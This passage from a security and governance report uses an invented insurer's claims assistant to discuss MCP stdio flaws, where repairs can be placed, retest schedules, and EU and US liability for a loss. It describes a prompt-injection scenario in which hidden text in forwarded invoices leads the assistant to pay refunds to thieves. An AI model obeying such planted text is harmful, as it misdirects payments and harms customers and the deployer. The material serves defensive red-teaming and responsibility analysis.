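Some products have changed, although the launching mechanism remains the same. LiteLLM fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7. OX's summary table also marks Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched and Upsonic as having added a warning, but lists six others only as "reported". Those six may have been fixed since, so deployers should check the current release notes. The advisory now includes vulnerability numbers for LangBot and Flowise that the summary table lacked. The two documents also give different numbers for Jaaz, and the one in the table belongs to Bisheng, so searching by number alone could lead to the wrong flaw.

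Both sides of the dispute agree that local MCP servers can be dangerous, but they disagree about who should guard against the danger. ITPro reports that after the dispute began, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio adapters and left developers to secure them. Under the MCP project's current policy, which is more detailed, the SDKs do not protect an application from a malicious local server or a server from a malicious application, and whoever runs a local server with reduced privileges must enforce the separation. Cantina, a security company, notes that the project's guidance already treats setting up a local server as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing.

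The protocol's 28 July revision lists no change to how applications start stdio servers. Kale argues that the revision as a whole moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run (*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, 2026). Anthropic is also no longer the only party to persuade, because it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025 (*Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, TechTarget).

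### Where a repair can go

The MCP dispute was largely about where to put the repair. The four possible places differ in speed, reach and side effects:

| Place | Speed | Reach | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Usually months, and at least a year to remove a feature | Every application that adopts the new version | Applications and servers that rely on the old behaviour |
| Shared library | Days or weeks to release, then as long as each product takes to update | Products that use the library and install the update | Unusual but legitimate uses |
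| Product | Days to months | All customers at once for a hosted service, otherwise those who update | Features of that product |
| Deployer's configuration | Hours | One deployer | The tools or options it switches off |

A protocol change reaches the most products but usually has to wait for a scheduled release. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in November that new versions will normally appear on the last Tuesday of March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. New features must be final two and a half months before release, so a rule about launching commands that missed the mid-January deadline would wait until September. Critical security fixes can still be added in the last month if the core maintainers approve them by a full vote, but this exception probably wouldn't help with the stdio dispute because the project regards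 the disputed behaviour as intended.

Withdrawing a feature takes longer, because the project must wait at least twelve months after marking it for removal. Developers need that time to adapt their applications. When the July version dropped sessions, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that applications relying on session identifiers would need some changes.

The official SDKs can be updated quickly. All four in the project's top support tier handled the July version on the day it came out. Anthropic put SDK downloads at over 400 million a month that July, so a safer default in the SDKs would reach many developers. Contrary to OX's claim, the protection would not spread instantly. An application that pins its SDK version, as careful deployers do, keeps the old default until somebody updates it, and one that starts programs with its own code gets no protection from the SDK.

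The insurer should guard against the wrong payment in more than one place. Its clerk can start approving payees today, and the processor's name check can replace most of that work when it arrives. If the insurer finds a stdio option in its gateway, it can switch the option off within the hour unless one of its tools needs it. It can then install the gateway's fix after testing it.

### Checking the repair

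The team first repeats the original attack. For the processor's name check, it sends the recorded payment request straight to the processor's test account, and the server should refuse it every time. Testing a fixed rule takes only a few repetitions but many variations, so the team also tries a missing name, a slightly different spelling, a joint account and a payee changed after approval. Upsonic's and Flowise's lists of permitted commands would have passed a test that tried only a forbidden command.

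The new check also has to let honest customers through. If it refuses 6 of 200 valid test claims (3%) because of hyphens or married names, the insurer needs a clerk to handle such refusals. Otherwise, someone under pressure from angry customers will eventually turn the check off.

A change to the model calls for a different test, because it alters how often an attack works. The reported e-mail worked 20 times in 50 before the repair. If it works 0 times in 50 afterwards, the rate has clearly fallen, but it could still be as high as 6%. The developer may also have trained the model on that e-mail, so the team writes new ones with the same aim and different wording. It runs them in the private copy with the clerk's approval step switched off, because that step could otherwise hide the failure of the repair.

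Finally, the team confirms that the repair is in the product it uses. According to OX's advisory, the suppliers of DocsGPT and Letta had repaired their own websites, but the latest open-source version of DocsGPT and every version of Letta were affected. A customer testing the website would have seen a fix that was missing from the copy on its own machines. The insurer would make the same mistake if it tested the processor's test account and never asked whether the live service has the same check.

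### When a result expires

A test result expires for any path on which something important changes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the assistant's twelve components has a 5% chance of changing in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that a component stays the same for a month is 0.95, so the chance that at least one has changed is

after one month: 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

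after three months: 1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

An annual test of the whole assistant would therefore be out of date for most of the year. A test of a single path stays current for longer. The wrong payment needed only five components, and the chance that at least one of them has changed is about 23% after one month and 54% after three. The team can keep a list of the components on each path and retest a path only when one of them changes.

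Real components change at different rates. The index changes whenever a claim closes, while the embedding model may stay the same for a year, and about half of the registry servers that Kraishan could compare had changed at some point. Changes also cluster, because one new model version may lead the insurer to edit the system prompt and update the framework in the same week.

Tests triggered by changes also depend on somebody noticing them. If half the changes in the example come without notice, each component has a 2.5% chance of an unnoticed change in a month. The chance that the assistant contains at least one is then 26% after one month (1 − 0.975¹²) and 60% after three. The insurer needs scheduled tests as well, perhaps a short run of its highest-ranked paths every month and a fuller one every quarter. These events should prompt a test sooner:

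| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or replaced model | All paths on which the model reads outside text |
| Changed tool description or server address | Paths that involve that server, before the assistant uses it again |
| Edited system prompt | A short sample from every path |
| New permission, key or spending limit | The affected tool directly, then the paths that reach it |
| New component | The data-flow diagram first, then any new paths |
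| Repair by any supplier | The original attack, variations on it and honest requests |
| New kind of attack made public | Paths with the same entry point |
| Break-in at a supplier | That supplier's files and connections, after replacing any keys it held |

The MCP Security Interest Group is still discussing whether a change to an approved tool should count as a new version, require fresh approval or be treated as a security event. Meanwhile, the insurer can require fresh approval for every change to the payment server, even a corrected spelling mistake, because a person can read one description in a minute.

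The next MCP release is scheduled for 30 March 2027, and the official SDKs should have test versions about six weeks earlier. The insurer can run its payment path on a test version in its private copy and report any problem in time for the maintainers to fix it before the release.

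## Deciding which supplier or deployer is responsible

A retest shows whether a repair works, but not who should have made it or who covers a loss that occurs before the repair. Suppose thieves had found the insurer's flaw before the red team did. They run a fake hotel-booking site and hide the text of the first test e-mail in its invoices. Within a week, 500 honest customers forward these invoices with claims of £480 each. If the hidden text works 40% of the time, as it did in the test, the assistant sends 200 refunds to the thieves, a loss of £96,000.

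### Four questions about one loss

Asking who is responsible for the £96,000 combines four questions: who caused the flaw, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, who must act now, and who pays.

The thieves caused the loss, but they relied on a model that followed instructions in an invoice, so the model developer is the first candidate for having caused the flaw. The payment processor could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should often place the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In an invented example, a clerk who spends two minutes checking each of 40,000 payments a year works about 1,330 hours, which costs about £26,700 at £20 an hour. If the processor builds a name check for £50,000 and 500 of its customers use it, each customer's share is £100. The insurer might spend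 another £5,000 supplying its policyholders' names.

This answer depends on how many customers share the check. If only the insurer wanted it, the check would cost £55,000 and the clerk would be cheaper for the first two years.

The insurer must act first, however the other questions are answered, because it can have a clerk approve payees from today and it still owes 200 customers their refunds. The company that ends up paying may have had nothing to do with the assistant. For example, if the insurer has fraud cover with a £25,000 excess, the company that sold it the cover pays the remaining £71,000.

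*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) draws a related distinction between backward-looking accountability, which involves blame and punishment, and forward-looking accountability, which involves duties to keep records and answer questions. A company can accept a forward-looking duty without admitting blame, as Anthropic did when it took on the repairs after the Irregular evaluation cases. But it can't reconstruct records it never kept, so an insurer that didn't log the model's input may never learn why the 200 payments went out.

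### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "the problem of many hands" for government decisions to which so many officials contribute that nobody seems responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and described three further barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds that the same barriers impede accountability for machine learning.

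All four appear in the claims assistant. Each wrong payment involved five components. The model developer says in its defence that models sometimes follow hidden instructions, as if the flaw were inevitable. The clerk can say that the assistant approved the payee, and the framework's licence disclaims liability.

Thompson's officials worked for one government, but in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) consider systems whose many contributors work for separate companies, connected by flows of data. No company in such a chain controls the outcome, and each can see only the few others it deals with. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The processor can't see the invoice behind a payment request, and the insurer can't see which mail library the e-mail server's developer chose. Suppliers also offer their services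 on standard terms and often from other countries, which makes it harder for a customer to find out more or to sue.

Their account explains why blame is hard to divide but gives less help in dividing it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, but they are unweighted and can point to different companies. In the insurer's case, the model developer knows most about how its model fails, the insurer controls what the assistant may do, and the processor could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Evidence on how real chains work is also limited. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the empirical record of relationships between the companies "relatively underdeveloped".

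### Upstream, downstream or in the middle

A lawmaker who wants simpler rules can put most of the duties on one party. The obvious choice is the upstream supplier, particularly the model developer, because improving a model helps every product built on it. The developer also sees attacks on thousands of customers, while the insurer sees only attacks on itself.

But a model developer doesn't know what an instruction will do in each product. "Send the refund to this account" is an attack in the claims assistant but ordinary work in an accounts department. If the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, no developer could meet a duty to prevent it, and developers would probably respond to such a duty by forbidding payments altogether. Other upstream suppliers are volunteers, who might stop publishing their software if they were held responsible.

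Duties on deployers avoid this difficulty. The insurer chose the suppliers, set the £500 limit and profits from faster claims, and it is the only company in the chain that has a contract with the customers. But a deployer can't act on a risk it has no way to see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that suppliers tend to keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when components interact. A small insurer has little power to demand more information. If the law still held it responsible for everything, it would in effect have to cover losses its suppliers caused.

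Shared platforms, such as model hubs, marketplaces and clouds, sit between suppliers and deployers and can protect all their users at once. A marketplace that removes a malicious skill protects thousands of deployers who would never have examined it. However, a platform can inspect only components, not the products people build from them, so it would have found nothing wrong with any part of the payment path. Strict duties would also burden small publishers and give a few large companies more control over who may sell software.

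It seems best to assign each duty to the party able to carry it out. Model developers can disclose known failure modes and announce changes, platforms can remove malware and warn those who installed it, and deployers can limit what a misled model may do. This doesn't settle who should pay for any losses, because an attack could still succeed even if all three did their part.

### What EU law reaches

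Suppose the insurer's Irish subsidiary uses the same assistant for customers in the European Union. Several EU laws would then apply to parts of the case, though the best-known one barely applies to the wrong payment.

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system. The insurer assembled its assistant and uses it under its own name, so it is probably both.

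The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text, as amended on 27 July 2026. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an insurer that bought a general chatbot and used it to price health cover would become the provider of a high-risk system.

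The original provider then loses that role but has to help its successor. Under the amended text, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation, all of which would be useful to a red team. But the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious supplier can do so in its standard terms.

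Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the list of parts, which already included tools, services and components. The requirement does not cover parts offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the part is a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, the makers of these exempt parts should instead be encouraged to publish documentation such as model cards.

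If the claims assistant were high-risk, the insurer would need agreements with the model developer, the cloud company, the payment processor and the other commercial suppliers. It would get none from the gateway project or the framework's start-up, and probably none from the university group behind the embedding model. The exception leaves a large gap because it covers the gateway, which holds every key. However, developers of free software could hardly sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it, and the insurer can test its own copy.

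The assistant is probably not high-risk anyway. For insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives health insurance claims management as an example outside the list, because checking a claim or calculating a payment is different from assessing a person's risk. Travel claims for foreign hospital bills look similar. These examples don't settle the matter, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The insurer should also be careful about adding features, because a system with a broad purpose that includes one high-risk use counts as high-risk as a whole, according to William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services*.

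These duties do not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that rules for the listed uses, including insurance pricing, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

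*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act already requires providers of the most advanced models, those classed as general-purpose models with systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The insurer's hosted model may well be in this class, but the duty concerns harms on the scale of society, so its developer can comply fully without testing whether an invoice can redirect £480.

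If the insurer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), responsibility becomes less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) argues that below a certain amount of retraining, the original provider seems to remain responsible for compliance, even though it didn't make the change. The insurer's version could then have new biases and risks that nobody has to document.

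The **Cyber Resilience Act** covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting its security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

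In the claims assistant, the reporting duty covers the vector database, if its maker sells it as software, and commercial open-source products such as the agent framework. It doesn't cover the insurer, which sells no software, and largely excludes a hosted model that isn't part of a product. A red-team finding alone doesn't have to be reported, because nobody has exploited the flaw. After the week in which the thieves exploited it, the framework's developers would have to decide whether the weakness is in their code, and they could reasonably say that it isn't.

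The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault. It expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old directive still covers earlier products. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

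None of the £96,000 qualifies. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can claim only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. A refund sent to the wrong account isn't any of these losses.

The directive could matter if the assistant hurt somebody. Suppose hidden text makes it cancel a guarantee to a foreign hospital, the hospital stops treatment, and the patient's condition worsens. If a court accepted that a defect in the software caused the injury, the patient could claim full compensation from the insurer, which counts as a manufacturer because it developed a product for its own use. She could also claim from the maker of a defective component. The attacker's part in the harm would not reduce what the insurer or component maker owes her, and no contract term could exclude their liability.

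Whoever pays can then try to recover money from the others. But if the insurer waived that right in its contract with a small software company, it can't recover money from that company. Free software that developers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt, but the insurer is still responsible for any it built into the assistant.

This directive also affects how a company should treat its red-team reports. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. Skipping tests to avoid creating such evidence would leave any flaw in place without giving the manufacturer a defence. The defence that nobody could have discovered a defect depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew.

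**Insurance rules.** Existing insurance law bears most directly on the wrong payment. In August 2025, EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion on how that law applies to AI. AAE (2025), the European association of actuaries, notes that the opinion covers systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it leaves ultimate responsibility with the insurer, including for AI from other companies. If a supplier withholds information to protect its intellectual property, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, audits or its own tests.

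The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial companies since January 2025, gives the insurer some help in obtaining those terms. According to Hannes Snellman's copy of the act, contracts for services that support critical functions must include rights of access, inspection and audit. The act also requires suppliers to cooperate in the threat-led penetration tests that regulators require of selected companies, which imitate real attackers on live systems. The supplier and the insurer may agree on a different form of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers.

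| EU rule | Reaches in the claims assistant | Applies to the wrong payment? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Probably nothing while the assistant only handles claims | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Hosted model, if it has systemic risk | Only by making the model generally safer |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Vector database and agent framework, if sold as software, and perhaps the gateway | Only if attackers exploited a flaw in one of them |
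| Product Liability Directive | Most of the software, including the insurer's own | No, because the loss is only money |
| DORA and insurance law | The insurer and its contracts with technology suppliers | Yes, through the insurer |

The payment processor is hard to classify under DORA because its main service is financial and may not count as a technology service. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that real AI value chains are often far more complex than the roles in the AI Act.

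### The United States

American law leaves more of this to contracts. If the insurer's US branch lost the money, its lawyers would start with what the processor promised. They could also claim negligence, but in many states the economic loss rule bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly when a contract already governs the matter. Payment law would not help the insurer much more. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a bank can usually treat an order as the customer's own if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer, and each of the 200 requests carried the insurer's valid key.

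In the United States, as in Europe, sector rules place responsibility on the deployer. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an association of state regulators, issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and roughly half the states have adopted it. Insurers must still follow existing insurance law when they use other companies' AI, and under the bulletin they should also vet suppliers and seek audit rights.

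State laws on frontier AI apply mainly to a few large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York has passed a similar law. These laws may cover the developer of the insurer's hosted model, but they don't cover the e-mail server's developer, the skill's publisher or the framework's start-up, because none of them trains such a model.

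### Salesloft Drift

The theft of customer data through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 shows that the four questions can have different answers. Drift is a chat tool that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at services such as Salesforce and Google Workspace so that it could copy visitors' details into the customers' own records.

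McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen OAuth tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected. Most of the stolen data was business contact information, but the intruders also searched it for passwords and cloud keys, which could have let them into other systems.

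Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and then revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. At first the danger appeared limited to those connections. On 28 August, Google's investigators announced that tokens for Drift's e-mail integration had also been stolen, and that someone had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advises customers to treat every credential linked to Drift as compromised, according to The Stack's *Google says Salesloft Drift compromised Workspace accounts*.

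Salesforce said the breach did not come from a vulnerability in its core platform. ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* reports that Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that the intruders had only looked around Salesloft's core systems and had not breached them. Both statements can be true and still give little reassurance to a customer whose records were copied with a token that worked as designed.

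Salesloft was mainly responsible for causing the data theft, because attackers took the Drift tokens from its systems. Responsibility for preventing it is harder to assign, because Salesloft could have protected the tokens better and customers could have given Drift access to fewer records. The companies that could revoke the tokens could act fastest. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that Google disabled its Drift integration, and that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace.

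Customers themselves had to replace the credentials for every service connected to Drift, search their logs for misuse and, in many cases, warn their own customers. How much of the cost, if any, they recovered from Salesloft is not public. TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued* mentions a class action against Salesforce, but that suit alleges that a breach in March 2025 exposed data on customers of the insurance group Farmers, which appears to be a separate matter.

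In the claims assistant, the e-mail-sending tool server plays the same role as Drift because it holds a credential for the insurer's mail provider. The insurer can limit that credential to sending, so that someone who stole it could not read the mailbox, and should find out now how to revoke it.

### Shared-responsibility models and contract terms

Cloud companies have long published diagrams that divide responsibility for security between themselves and their customers. Amazon calls its part security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, machines and basic services, and the customer's part security "in" the cloud, meaning data, settings and access rights. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Microsoft takes on more of the responsibility when a customer buys more of these layers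 ready-made.

These diagrams help settle who patches a server and prevent the common mistake of assuming that the cloud company protects everything. But each one covers only one supplier and its customer. The insurer could collect a diagram from every supplier and find that all of them assign payee matching to "the customer", or that none includes it. The diagrams are also summaries, so the contract governs in a dispute.

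Four kinds of term matter most to a red team:

| Term | Common version | What the insurer needs for the payment path |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | A yearly report from the supplier's own auditor | The same report, plus written answers about named checks |
| Right to test | No security testing without permission | Standing permission for listed test accounts and kinds of attack |
| Notice of changes | New terms on a website, and a date when an old model retires | A message before any change to the model, a tool description or an address |
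| Liability cap | The fees of the past twelve months, with indirect losses excluded | A higher cap for payments to the wrong account |

The right to test and notice of changes require little work from suppliers and are probably the easiest terms to negotiate. A tool server's developer, for example, can send an automatic message whenever a description changes. An audit report is less valuable than it looks, because auditors check the controls that the supplier has listed and are likely to miss any that everybody forgot.

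Who pays depends more often on liability caps than on who was responsible. Suppose the insurer pays the model developer £30,000 a year and the processor £12,000, and each contract caps liability at one year's fees. Even if both companies accepted full blame, the insurer could recover at most £42,000 of its £96,000 loss. Either company might also argue that it owes nothing because a misdirected payment is an indirect loss. The framework's developers owe nothing, because its open-source licence offers the software "as is".

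For small suppliers, the insurer does better to limit what the component can do than to demand unlimited liability. A developer who earns £600 a year from the e-mail server can't sensibly promise to cover a loss of £96,000. The developer would refuse, raise the price or go bankrupt after the first claim, and the insurer would recover little in each case.

### A responsibility table for the wrong payment

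The table below gives answers to the four questions for the insurer's finding, with the thieves' week as the harm. The contracts and figures are invented.

| Party | Part in the flaw | Cost of prevention | Must do now | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model obeyed text in an invoice | High, and never complete | Train the model on similar e-mails | Nothing, because its terms promise no resistance to injection |
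| Framework's developers | Their code passed on an account number from an attachment without a warning | Low, but a warning helps only deployers who act on it | Release the warning | Nothing, under the licence |
| Payment processor | Paid without comparing the payee with the customer | £100 for each customer, if 500 share the check | Try to recall the payments and build the check | **Disputed: from nothing to £12,000** |
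| Insurer | Let the assistant pay up to £500 without a clerk | £26,700 a year for the clerk | Refund the 200 customers and approve payees by hand | The £25,000 excess |
| Insurer's fraud insurer | None | None | Assess the claim | £71,000, less anything recovered from the processor |

Most of the cells are easy to fill once the questions are separated. The insurer can refund its customers without proving anything about the model, and the processor can build the check without admitting that it should already have existed.

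The processor's payment is still disputed because its contract requires it to check the key and the spending limit but doesn't mention the payee's name. The insurer can argue that a payments specialist should have known to match payees with customers. The processor can reply that it never received the customers' names, and that the insurer chose to let software approve payments. As in the MCP command-launching dispute, each side can point to a safeguard the other could have added. A court might divide the loss, but a lawsuit over at most £12,000 would cost more than either side could win, so the fraud insurer will probably absorb the loss.

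One sentence in the contract about who matches the payee would have settled this cell in advance. The timing of the red team's report could also change it. If the thieves had struck two months after the processor received the report, the processor could no longer say it didn't know about the risk. But the insurer would have known for even longer, and if it had let the assistant go on paying without a clerk, its fraud insurer might refuse the claim and leave it to bear the whole £96,000 loss.
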